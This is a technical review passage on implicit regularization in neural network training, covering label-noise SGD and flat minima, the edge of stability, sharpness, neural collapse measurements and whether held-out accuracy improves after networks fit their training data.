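*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) first showed that label noise reduces the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. At an exact fit under squared loss, this average is proportional to the trace of the loss's Hessian. They proved that the weights leave a perfect fit if moving along the solution set would lower this average, and otherwise stay nearby. But their proof covered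 only about η^−1.6 steps, in which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes as the step size η goes to zero.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) chained many such local arguments together to show that training comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus λR. R is roughly a quarter of the trace when steps are small, and λ = ησ²/B, where B is the batch size. Larger steps and smaller batches therefore strengthen the effect, and momentum of 0.9 strengthens it tenfold. Li and colleagues then described the whole path over on the order of 1/η² steps.

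The slow time scale matters when the step size falls during a run. Halving the step size roughly doubles the steps needed to fit the data but quadruples the steps needed for a given amount of drift. With two tenfold cuts spaced evenly through the run, the first third contributes about 99% of the sum of η² over all steps. If a run reaches full accuracy only after the cuts, extra epochs add little drift. Adam has the same two time scales, according to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), but it reduces a different measure of sharpness.

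### When the drift improves accuracy

Li and colleagues proved that label noise helps in sparse regression, where only k of d inputs affect the answer. In their model, each coefficient w is written as u² − v². The smallest possible value of u² + v² is then |w|, so reducing the trace reduces a weighted sum of the absolute coefficients, which is a standard way to find sparse solutions. Training with label noise therefore recovers the right coefficients from on the order of k log d examples.

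Gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts in the kernel regime, where the initial weights are so large that training hardly changes them relative to their size, and the model behaves like a linear one with fixed features. With d = 10,000 inputs, of which k = 10 matter, k log d is about 92 (times an unspecified constant). Gradient descent from the kernel regime with 1,000 examples would still have at least 90% of the expected error of always predicting zero. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent from small weights also favours sparse solutions, so the comparison depends on starting with large ones.

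Blanc and colleagues saw a similar gain when they recovered a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly reached zero with and without label noise. Test error then levelled off at a high value without noise, but with noise it fell to zero on a time scale proportional to 1/η².

Damian and colleagues started with two ResNet-18 solutions that had 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but generalized poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other had 48%, because the researchers had first made the network memorize random labels. They then continued training from each solution, flipping each training label with probability 0.2 at every step. Test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary minibatch training in the first case and to within one percentage point of it in the second, while the trace of the Hessian fell. These runs are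 good evidence that label noise can improve a solution that generalizes poorly, but they give much less reason to add it to ordinary minibatch training, which reached about the same accuracy without it.

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* that, for one class of two-layer networks, training with label noise reaches the flattest of all perfect fits in on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the step size. In that solution, all hidden units give the same response to any given training example. The proof requires a fixed second layer, particular activation functions such as z³ + z, and at least as many input dimensions as examples.

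Ordinary minibatch sampling does not supply this kind of noise when the network fits its data exactly. Every example's gradient is then zero, so every minibatch gradient is also zero and the weights stop changing. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a dataset with two copies of each input, labeled differently. They suggest that any data hard enough to fit might have a similar effect. Augmentation and contradictory labels could therefore keep a real network's weights changing, but the theorems do not cover them.

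Cross-entropy normally has no finite minimum for the weights to drift along, but label flipping creates one. In the two-class version of Damian and colleagues' theory, the best margin is log((1 − p)/p) for a flipping probability p, which is 1.39 when p is 0.2. Standard label smoothing, which trains on a fixed mixture of the two labels, leads to the same margin but does not produce this drift, because it adds no fresh noise at each step.

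### Large steps rule out sharp solutions

Step size restricts the choice even without noise. Near a minimum with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1 and the weights swing back and forth across the minimum, moving farther from it with each step.

In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.15 rules out every solution with a trace above 13.3. Gradient descent from (4, 0.275), just off the curve, at first swings more and more widely across the valley. The swings make r large, so u² − v² shrinks, and after about 20 steps the weights settle where the trace is about 10. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found a similar feedback in general losses, where third-order terms lower the sharpness near 2/η. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026)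 proved that gradient descent can converge in this regime for a class of losses that depend on the product of two weights, including binary cross-entropy.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that real networks reach this limit on their own. Under full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue usually rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. The loss rises and falls from step to step but decreases over longer periods. When the researchers trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to avoid the limit, the eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent would have needed at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit throughout training. At a step size of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

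When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new, higher limit. Decaying the step size can therefore make a network sharper late in training.

Cross-entropy has the opposite effect at the end of a run. Its second derivative with respect to a two-class margin is p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the correct class. This derivative is 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so sharpness can fall in the terminal phase simply because margins grow. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, kept rising while the sharpness of the loss fell. A late drop in sharpness under cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence that the network has moved to a different kind of solution.

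With minibatches, sharpness does not settle at a single level, though Cohen and colleagues note that larger steps and smaller batches both lower it. *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry* (Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the reason. If the examples curve the loss in separate directions, a minibatch takes too large a step in the directions of the examples it contains and none in the others. In the paper's approximation, SGD on 50,000 such examples in batches of 128 becomes unstable once the sharpness exceeds about 0.05/η, roughly a fortieth of the full-batch limit. This threshold is higher when the examples' curvatures are more aligned. The analysis requires a minimum at finite weights, so it does not apply to pure cross-entropy on perfectly fitted data.

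For minibatch training, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) recommends instead measuring the curvature of each batch's loss along the direction of that batch's update. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) reports that even in one full-batch run, which used weight decay, sharpness settled near 80 when the formula predicted 99.98.

### Noise can also lead to sharper solutions

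SGD does not always favor flat solutions, though many researchers have concluded from such results that it does. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) constructed counterexamples in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. One is a two-weight loss with four minima, two flatter ones with trace 8 − 2a and two sharper ones with trace 8 + 10a, for a positive constant a. The minibatch noise is proportional to the first weight, which is zero at the sharper minima. With strong enough noise, SGD cannot settle at either flatter minimum, so if it converges at all, it converges to a sharper one.

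In another of their examples, the loss for a single weight w is xw²/2, and x is randomly either 1 or slightly below −1. The average loss has its maximum at w = 0. But with a step size of 1, the first draw of x = 1 sends w to exactly zero, where it stays. Ziyin and colleagues describe these as toy problems far from practice. The examples disprove the claim that SGD always favours flatness, but they do not show how often real networks behave this way.

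Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, come closer to an answer with a model they can solve exactly, a deep linear network with several outputs and noisy labels. They assume small steps and build on earlier results that, among equally good solutions, SGD favours those where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. This variation is a sum of each output's sensitivity to the network's weights, scaled by that output's label noise. The trace, which measures sharpness, is the same sum without the noise scaling. If every output has equal, independent noise, the two sums are proportional and SGD ends at the flattest solution. If the noise is unequal, SGD can reduce the sensitivity of a noisy output by increasing that of a less noisy one even more, and the total sensitivity can rise without limit. For a very deep network with two outputs, one with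 ten times the label noise of the other (in standard deviation), the simplest case of the formula gives about three times the minimum sharpness.

This does not contradict the earlier theorems on label noise because, as Xu and colleagues note, those theorems allow only one output, so the noise cannot differ between outputs. In experiments with small nonlinear networks, including transformers, more unequal noise also produced sharper solutions. When the researchers switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped, which links it to the noise. They suggest that unequal noise may also cause sharpening in language models, because some next words are far more predictable than others. Their theory does not cover large steps, which might suppress the effect.

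| Result | Noise it assumes | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|
| Blanc and colleagues; Damian and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Fresh, independent noise on the label of a single output | Towards a smaller trace |
| Li and colleagues, second case | Equal noise in every weight direction | Random movement along the solution set, with a drift that lowers the product of the nonzero eigenvalues |
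| Damian and colleagues, constructed example | Minibatch noise | Around a cycle that never ends |
| Ziyin and colleagues | Minibatch noise that vanishes at the sharper minima | To a sharper minimum |
| Xu and colleagues | Label noise on several outputs, equal or unequal | To the flattest solution only if the noise is equal |

### The same function can be sharp or flat

Noise can lower sharpness without changing predictions. If the two-weight model multiplies an input x by uv, then (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) give the same output for every x. The long drift from one to the other lowers the trace from 16.06 to 2 but has no effect on test error. In the sparse-regression model, by contrast, different points on the solution set have different coefficients, so the drift can improve predictions.

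*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that in any network of ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the output unchanged for all inputs. The first layer's second derivatives are divided by α², since the same absolute change in a weight is now a smaller relative change, and the next layer's are multiplied by α². Choosing a suitable α can therefore make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp.

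Ziyin and colleagues point out that, despite this argument, flatter solutions may still generalize better among those that gradient-based training actually reaches. The close correlation between trace and test accuracy in Damian and colleagues' ResNet runs fits that possibility, but it comes from one architecture, one dataset and three random seeds per setting. Before comparing the sharpness of two networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, one should rescale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. This removes the rescaling freedom that Dinh and colleagues exploited, though under cross-entropy the network with larger margins will still tend to look flatter.

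## Measuring what happens to the last layer

Last-layer features are easier to interpret than sharpness, which is hard to compare between networks. Running the training images through the network once gives a vector of these features for each image. In neural collapse, the vectors of each class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. Papyan and colleagues divided neural collapse into four parts, each with its own measurement.

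### The four measurements

Suppose there are C classes with equally many training examples, and each example has a feature vector h. The average of h over class c is the class mean μ_c, and the average of the class means is the global mean μ_G. The centred class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G. Two matrices describe the spread:

S_W = average over all examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

S_B = average over the classes of m_c m_cᵀ

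**Within-class spread.** The spread within classes becomes negligible next to the spread between them. The usual measure is

tr(S_W S_B⁺)/C,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and S_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S_B, which inverts S_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. The centred means add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 directions, or 9 out of 512 for a ResNet-18 with ten classes. Rounding errors give S_B tiny eigenvalues in the other directions. Inverting those would swamp the result, so the code should keep only the C − 1 largest eigenvalues.

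**Equal lengths and angles.** The centred class means approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. Mathematicians call this limiting arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. The standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average measures how unequal the lengths are, and the average of |cosine + 1/(C − 1)| over all pairs measures how far the angles are from their limit. Both should fall towards zero. The cosines cannot all be lower than −1/(C − 1), because the sum of C unit vectors has squared length C + C(C − 1) × (average cosine), which cannot be negative.

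The target cosine is −0.111 with ten classes, an angle of about 96 degrees, and −0.001 with 1,000 classes, practically a right angle. Random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so a small average deviation from the target is weak evidence of collapse on a problem the size of ImageNet.

**Alignment.** The final classifier's weight vector for each class, w_c, comes to point along that class's centred mean. If W has the weight vectors as rows and M has the centred means as columns, the measure is the distance between Wᵀ and M after dividing each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

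**Nearest-mean agreement.** The network comes to predict the class whose mean is nearest to h. The measure is the share of examples on which the network's prediction differs from the nearest-mean class. Papyan and colleagues computed it on test images, using class means from the training images.

These four measurements are not independent evidence. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the first two parts hold exactly, the maximum-margin classifier that Soudry and colleagues derived for fixed features has weight vectors proportional to the centred means. Nearest-mean agreement then follows. If h and m_c are measured from the global mean, the squared distance between them is |h|² − 2h·m_c + |m_c|². When all the means have the same length, only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the nearest mean also has the largest logit.

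### A three-class example

This example has three classes, two features and two training examples per class. Before collapse, class A has features (2, 1) and (2, −1), class B has (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), and class C has (−1, −1) and (−1, −3). The class means are (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the global mean is (0, 0). Every example lies one unit above or below its class mean, so S_W has diagonal entries 0 and 1. S_B has diagonal entries 2 and 8/3, and the off-diagonal entries of both matrices are zero. The spread measure is therefore (1 ÷ 8/3)/3 = 0.125. The classifier's weight vectors are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with no added constants.

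After collapse, the means are (2, 0), (−1, 1.732) and (−1, −1.732), which are 120 degrees apart. Each example lies only 0.1 above or below its mean, and the weight vectors are proportional to the means.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| tr(S_W S_B⁺)/C | 0.125 | 0.0017 |
| tr(S_W)/tr(S_B) | 0.214 | 0.0025 |
| Lengths of the centred means | 2, 2.24, 2.24 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Cosines between them | −0.45, −0.45, −0.60 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
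| Distance between classifier and means | 0.33 | 0 |

Before collapse, the classifier gives a new image with features (0.5, 1.2) a logit of 1.0 for class A and 0.7 for class B, so it predicts A, even though the image's features are closer to the mean of B. After collapse, the classifier and the nearest-mean rule both predict B.

The second row of the table is a simpler ratio that many later papers use, and it can differ greatly from the first. Suppose every feature vector has a third coordinate, equal to 5 for one example in each class and −5 for the other. The class means do not differ in that coordinate, so the pseudoinverse gives it no weight and the first measure stays at 0.0017, while the simpler ratio rises to 6.25. This network has collapsed only in the directions that separate its classes, and anyone who logs just one of the measures could misjudge it. Values also can't be compared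 between papers that use different measures.

### What the 2020 study observed

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three families of architecture (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They tried 10 initial step sizes for each of the three ImageNet networks and 25 for each of the other 18 combinations of architecture and dataset. For each combination they kept the run with the lowest final test error, so the published curves describe 21 well-tuned networks.

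As training went on, spread within classes shrank relative to spread between them, and the lengths, angles and classifier weights moved towards the symmetric pattern. Much of this happened after the networks had passed the accuracy threshold. (Over the same epochs, test accuracy usually rose a little and robustness rose more.)

Two choices limit how far the result generalizes. The researchers used no data augmentation, which would have spread out the features of each class. They also used weight decay in every run, so the study could not show whether collapse occurs without it.

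### Why the symmetric arrangement has the lowest loss

Most explanations of collapse start from a drastic simplification. They drop every layer below the last and treat the features themselves as free variables, which the optimizer can place anywhere. The quantity to minimize is then

average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²,

where H contains the features of all the examples, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and the penalty on H stands in for weight decay in the missing layers.

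The collapse of each class to a point is the easier half to derive. With the classifier fixed, an example's loss depends only on its feature vector and its label. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropy, which is convex in that vector (its graph curves upward or is flat in every direction), and a squared-length term, which is strictly convex. The sum therefore has a single lowest point, which is the same feature vector for every example with the same label.

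The argument about how the classes are arranged starts from the matrix of logits, Z = WH. Many pairs W and H produce the same Z. Kothapalli describes how Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the pair with the smallest total penalty, which is √(λ_W λ_H) times the sum of the singular values of Z. This penalty and the cross-entropy are both convex in Z, and when the classes are equally large, relabelling them changes neither. Averaging a Z that minimizes their sum over all relabellings therefore cannot increase that sum, so at least one minimizing Z treats all the classes alike, with one value for every correct logit and another for every wrong one.

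Adding the same constant to all of an example's logits does not change its cross-entropy, but it does change the penalty, which is smallest when the logits sum to zero. In the best table, each example therefore has a logit of s(1 − 1/C) for the correct class and −s/C for each of the others, for some scale s. In the factorization with the smallest penalty, the weight vectors are parallel to the class means, so the inner products between class means are proportional to these logits. The cosine between the means of two different classes is therefore (−1/C) ÷ (1 − 1/C) = −1/(C − 1).

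Zhu and colleagues also showed that if there are more feature dimensions than classes, any stationary point other than a global minimum has a direction in which the loss curves downward, so noisy gradient descent can escape it. Without weight decay, the same geometry comes from maximizing margins. Kothapalli reports that Ji and colleagues (2021) proved that, with free features and infinitely small steps, training approaches a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem for W and H together, and that the best solutions are the symmetric ones.

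This derivation doesn't use the images. It gives the same result for random labels as for true ones, as long as the network can fit them, so it cannot explain why a collapsed network classifies new images well. It also assumes that the earlier layers can produce whatever features are optimal for the last layer.

### From free features to real networks

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof of within-class collapse for deep networks trained end to end by gradient descent. The proof applies to networks that end with at least two linear layers and are trained on squared loss with weight decay.

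The proof depends on a balance between neighbouring linear layers. Weight decay favours splitting amplification evenly between them. To amplify by 4 through two layers, the penalty is 2² + 2² = 8 if each layer amplifies by 2, but 4² + 1² = 17 if one amplifies by 4 and the other by 1. A network that nearly fits its targets gives nearly the same output for every example in a class, so any differences between those examples' features must lie in directions that the last weight matrix ignores. If the last two weight matrices are balanced, the earlier one produces almost nothing in those directions, so the features must also be close together.

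The theorem requires the first layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10), no later layer to be wider than the one before it, and the activation function to be smooth and never flat. To prove the symmetric angles and the alignment, Jacot and colleagues also assume that the network either is close to a global minimum or fits the training data almost perfectly and stays stable at large step sizes. Extra linear layers help. If the linear layers together stretch some directions 100 times as much as others, perfect balance limits the ratio in the last layer to 10 with two linear layers and about 1.8 with eight. Standard image classifiers have only one linear layer after the last nonlinearity, so the theorem does not cover them.

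*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves a result for more familiar architectures. As the number of blocks grows, the global minima of ResNets and transformers with layer normalization approach full collapse, under either cross-entropy or squared loss. Depth matters because each block adds a correction to the features it receives. If L blocks share the work of moving the features into place, each moves them by about 1/L. A block with one linear layer then needs weights of size about 1/L, which add about 1/L² to the regularization penalty, so all L blocks together add only about 1/L. In a very deep network, the layers below the last can therefore place the features with very little penalty, much as the simplified model assumes.

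With two linear layers per block, each layer needs weights of size about 1/√L, so the total weight-decay penalty no longer shrinks as depth grows. Súkeník and colleagues therefore proved this case only for weight decay that weakens as networks get deeper. They also assume equally large classes, and they require identical inputs to have identical labels, which isn't true of ordinary text. Their theorem describes the best possible weights but doesn't establish whether training finds them. In their experiments on image datasets, deeper networks did collapse further.

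### When collapse begins

A network can reach full training accuracy hundreds of epochs before collapse, and collapse may never happen. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers on MNIST, using cross-entropy, Adam and mild weight decay. Training accuracy was at least 99% by epoch 20, but the ratio tr(S_W)/tr(S_B) never fell below 0.076 in 600 epochs and ended at 0.114. When Rupa switched from cross-entropy to squared loss after 200 epochs, the ratio dropped below 0.01 at about epoch 300.

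The cross-entropy result comes from one random seed. It also differs from what Papyan and colleagues saw under cross-entropy, but they trained convolutional networks with SGD rather than Adam. The optimizer may matter a good deal. Rupa cites a 2026 proof by Zhao and colleagues that AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, prevents convergence to neural collapse. A run that uses AdamW may therefore show an incomplete pattern no matter how long it continues.

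The strength of weight decay changed the timing too. In Rupa's MNIST runs with the switch to squared loss, the ratio crossed 0.01 at these epochs, on average over three seeds:

| Weight decay | Epoch at which the ratio fell below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 380 |
| 0.00005 | 290 |
| 0.0001 | 297 |
| 0.0005 | Never; the ratio stalled near 0.03 |

Wider networks collapsed sooner, at epoch 257 with 1,024 units per layer and at epoch 383 with 128.

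Rupa also proposes an indicator that takes little compute, the average length of the feature vectors. At the onset of collapse, this length was nearly the same across runs that shared a dataset and an architecture. It returned to about the same value even after the features were multiplied by 0.3 or 3 at the switch. But it gave no useful advance warning, because it changed at the same time as the spread. The value probably depends on the squared loss, whose fixed targets determine how long the features and weights need to be.

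### Earlier layers and departures from the pattern

Collapse also occurs in earlier layers. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images and measured the within-class spread in each layer. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the second collapsed later and less, and the first collapsed least. They describe this as a preliminary result from a single experiment, and it is unclear whether the earlier layers would eventually have collapsed fully.

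*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) also found that spread decreased with depth, in larger networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each, trained for 300 epochs under squared loss. Spread decreased in every layer with further training. In the last hidden layer, tr(S_W S_B⁺)/C fell from 1.25 at initialization to 0.004 at the end of training on MNIST, and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10.

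The same networks developed many units that output zero for every training image of some class. By the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were inactive in this way for a typical class, depending on the dataset. Most of these units still responded to other classes. This fits the geometry. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the angle between two class means is at most 90 degrees, and it reaches 90 degrees only if no unit is active for both classes. Class means of equal length that share no active units form exactly the symmetric arrangement after centring.

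Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto looked for the same symmetry in how units vary together. For each class, they computed the correlations between all pairs of units, then compared these patterns across classes. The distances between the patterns stayed very uneven, even though the class means had become nearly symmetric. The patterns also became less repeatable, with two random halves of the same class differing far more at the end of training than at the start. Correlation divides by each unit's variation, so it magnifies small differences that remain after the collapse. The findings do not contradict the standard measures, but show that symmetric means leave much of the layer's behaviour undetermined. The findings are correlational and cover only fully connected ReLU networks.

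Something similar happens in regression, although there are no classes to collapse. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained networks to predict continuous quantities, such as a person's age from a photograph or a simulated car's speed and steering angle. In the last few layers, the features came to lie almost entirely in a subspace with as many dimensions as the target. A linear map from these features predicted the target about as well as the full network did. They found that the collapse required weight decay.

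Their framework can also be used to find how far below the last layer collapse extends. At each layer, one computes the ratio of tr(S_W) to the total spread, tr(S_W + S_B), and compares the accuracy of the nearest-mean rule with that of the whole network. If the ratio is small and the accuracies are about the same, the classes are already separated at that layer, and the layers above it add little.

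### Training images collapse, test images do not

The spread measures so far all use training images. Hui and colleagues asked whether new images collapse too, and defined two forms of test collapse. In weak test collapse, every new image lands on one of the C class points, possibly the wrong one. Strong test collapse also requires that point to be the one for the image's correct class.

An argument about training set size rules out the strong version of collapse on test images. Collapse is supposed to occur for any size of training set, so if the strong version held, a network trained on ten images would classify new ones as accurately as possible. The weak version is logically possible, but it would still require the network to map a continuous range of images to a handful of exact points.

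To test both, Hui and colleagues trained networks for 80,000 steps on five image datasets, well past full training accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, within-class spread on the training images approached zero, while both versions of the test measure levelled off far above zero. The test spread did not become negligible in any setting, and in some settings, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, even the training spread did not.

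When the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, with each run stopped at the same very low loss, the spread fell on test images but rose on training images. The networks with lower training spread had therefore learned less about new images. These runs were finite, and with unlimited training, networks trained on the larger datasets might collapse just as far. But all real runs are finite, so a lower training spread is no reason to prefer one of two networks trained on different amounts of data.

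This does not conflict with the nearest-mean agreement that Papyan and colleagues measured on test images. A test feature can lie far from every class mean and still be closest to the mean of the class the classifier picks. The agreement measures whether the network picks the class with the nearest mean, and that class can be wrong.

### Good accuracy without collapse

Collapse on training images is neither sufficient nor necessary for generalization. A network could collapse perfectly on its training set and classify everything else at random. Hui and colleagues point out that a model trained for less than one epoch does not collapse, yet it can match the accuracy of one that has fitted its training set.

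In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally and compared collapse with a rival explanation, flatness. They first used grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes, because the delay separates changes that come with fitting from changes that come with generalization. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps and tracked two measures. The clustering measure divides the variation within each pair of classes by the squared distance between their means. Relative flatness multiplies the curvature of the loss in the last layer's weights by products of those weights, which avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues identified. Despite its name, a low value means a flat solution.

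The clustering measure began to fall while the network was still only memorizing. Relative flatness stayed high at first and dropped sharply only once test accuracy began to rise. This order suggests that collapse alone was not enough to improve test accuracy, but it cannot show what caused the improvement.

Han and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added loss term that rewarded loose clusters. The clustering measure rose throughout most of training and the angles between class means drifted away from the symmetric pattern, but training and validation accuracy were the same as in an ordinary run. This is strong evidence that collapse is not necessary for good generalization.

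In the opposite experiment, the researchers rewarded sharpness. A ResNet trained this way throughout on CIFAR-10 ended at about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best. When they removed the reward at epoch 200, validation accuracy returned to the ordinary level and the relative flatness measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. A vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet lost less accuracy, ending at about 38% instead of 43%.

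This half of the argument is weaker. A network that reaches 60% on ten classes without being flat has still generalized considerably, so flatness looks more like a condition for the best accuracy than for any generalization at all. Under cross-entropy, curvature is high only where the network is unsure of its answers, so the term that rewards sharpness conflicts with the training loss, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. That conflict could have caused the lost accuracy. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because they applied standard regularization after removing the term. In their summary, they call relative flatness "potentially necessary", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

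They also proved that collapse produces relative flatness, which would explain why the two so often appear together. Under exact collapse with k classes, centred means of length M and classifier weights equal to λ times those means, the measure is at most about

λ² k³ M⁴ e^(−λM²k/(k−1)).

With ten classes and M = 1, the bound falls from 1.5 at λ = 10 to 0.00009 at λ = 20, even though the arrangement of the features is the same. This measure can therefore fall simply because the logits grow, as ordinary sharpness can under cross-entropy.

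### The older claim that features compress

Before anyone had described neural collapse, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed that networks first fit the labels and then discard information about the inputs. They estimated the mutual information between a hidden layer and the input, which is how much knowing the layer's output reduces uncertainty about the input. They reported that this quantity fell late in training, and suggested that this compression was why networks generalize. Schneider and Prabhushankar recount the dispute that followed in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*. Saxe and colleagues (2019) argued that the finding does not extend to common activation functions, and researchers still disagree, partly because mutual information is hard to estimate.

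Before neural collapse is complete, how much compression a researcher finds depends on how coarsely they round the features. If each of 50,000 training images has its own feature vector, the vector identifies the image, which takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. If ten classes collapse completely, the vector identifies only the class, which takes 3.3 bits. But as long as any spread remains, the vectors are still distinct, and someone who could read them with unlimited precision would still recover all 15.6 bits. The ratio of within-class to between-class spread measures the same gradual loss of detail without depending on rounding.

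Schneider and Prabhushankar also avoided mutual information. At intervals during training, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the input image from a layer's output. In VGG, ResNet and linear classifiers on four image datasets, the reconstruction error stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, then rose late in training. The pattern was clearest near the output and too faint to see in the lowest layers.

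They proved that a linear classifier behaves this way on simplified data, in which each class has some examples with strong features and some with weak ones. The classifier becomes confident about the strong examples first, so its output distinguishes the two kinds, and reconstruction improves. Later, its confidence about the weak examples catches up, the outputs for both kinds converge, and the decoder's best reconstruction is something between the two. This convergence of examples within a class resembles the first part of neural collapse, so it supports a version of the compression claim for layers near the output.

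A counterexample from Han and colleagues counts against the claim that compression causes generalization, at least for geometric compression, since their ResNet kept its accuracy while its classes spread out. As Rupa describes it, Sakamoto and Sato (2026) derived a bound on generalization error from the shrinking of within-class variance and used it to explain grokking. This is weaker than the causal claim, because such a bound would make the shrinking sufficient for good test accuracy without ruling out networks that reach it another way.

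## Checking whether accuracy on new data still improves

Wider margins and tighter clusters on the training set do not guarantee better predictions on new data, so researchers need to measure accuracy on held-out examples separately as training continues. After a network reaches full training accuracy, its held-out accuracy usually changes by less than a percentage point. It can change much more, in either direction, when many training labels are wrong or when the network trains on adversarially altered images.

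### Before and after in 21 image classifiers

Papyan and colleagues recorded the test accuracy of their 21 selected networks at the first epoch with zero training error, which they defined as 99.9% or 99.6% training accuracy, and again at the last epoch. Test accuracy rose in 18 networks and fell in 3. Across all 21, the median change was +0.35 percentage points and the mean was +0.50.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
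|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell the most, from 65.04% to 62.38%. Three networks gained nearly 3 points each and account for over 80% of the net gain across all 21, while the other 18 gained 0.10 points on average. Some of the changes are tiny, such as 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, which is five of the 10,000 test images.

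Even these averages are probably too favourable, because the researchers kept only the runs with the best test accuracy at the last epoch, which tends to exclude runs that peaked early and then declined. The three falls are more striking because they appear despite this selection.

The two scheduled cuts in step size also make the table harder to interpret. A cut often improves test accuracy by itself, because the weights stop bouncing around a good solution. If a network reached full training accuracy before a cut, the gain shown in the table includes the effect of the cut as well as any effect of the extra epochs. To separate the two, one can save a checkpoint when the run reaches full training accuracy and train two copies from it, one with the step size lowered immediately and the other on the original schedule. If the first copy reaches the second's final test accuracy within a few epochs,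 the long run was unnecessary.

This comparison needs a large held-out set. If exactly one of the two checkpoints is right on 3% of the images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.17 percentage points with 10,000 images and 0.39 with 2,000. A gain of 0.35 points would be barely detectable with the larger set and too small to distinguish from noise with the smaller one.

The 2020 networks also trained without data augmentation, which lowered their accuracy. The ResNet-18 finished at 89.44% on CIFAR-10, while a five-layer convolutional network can exceed 90% with augmentation. The gains in the table may not carry over to a better training recipe.

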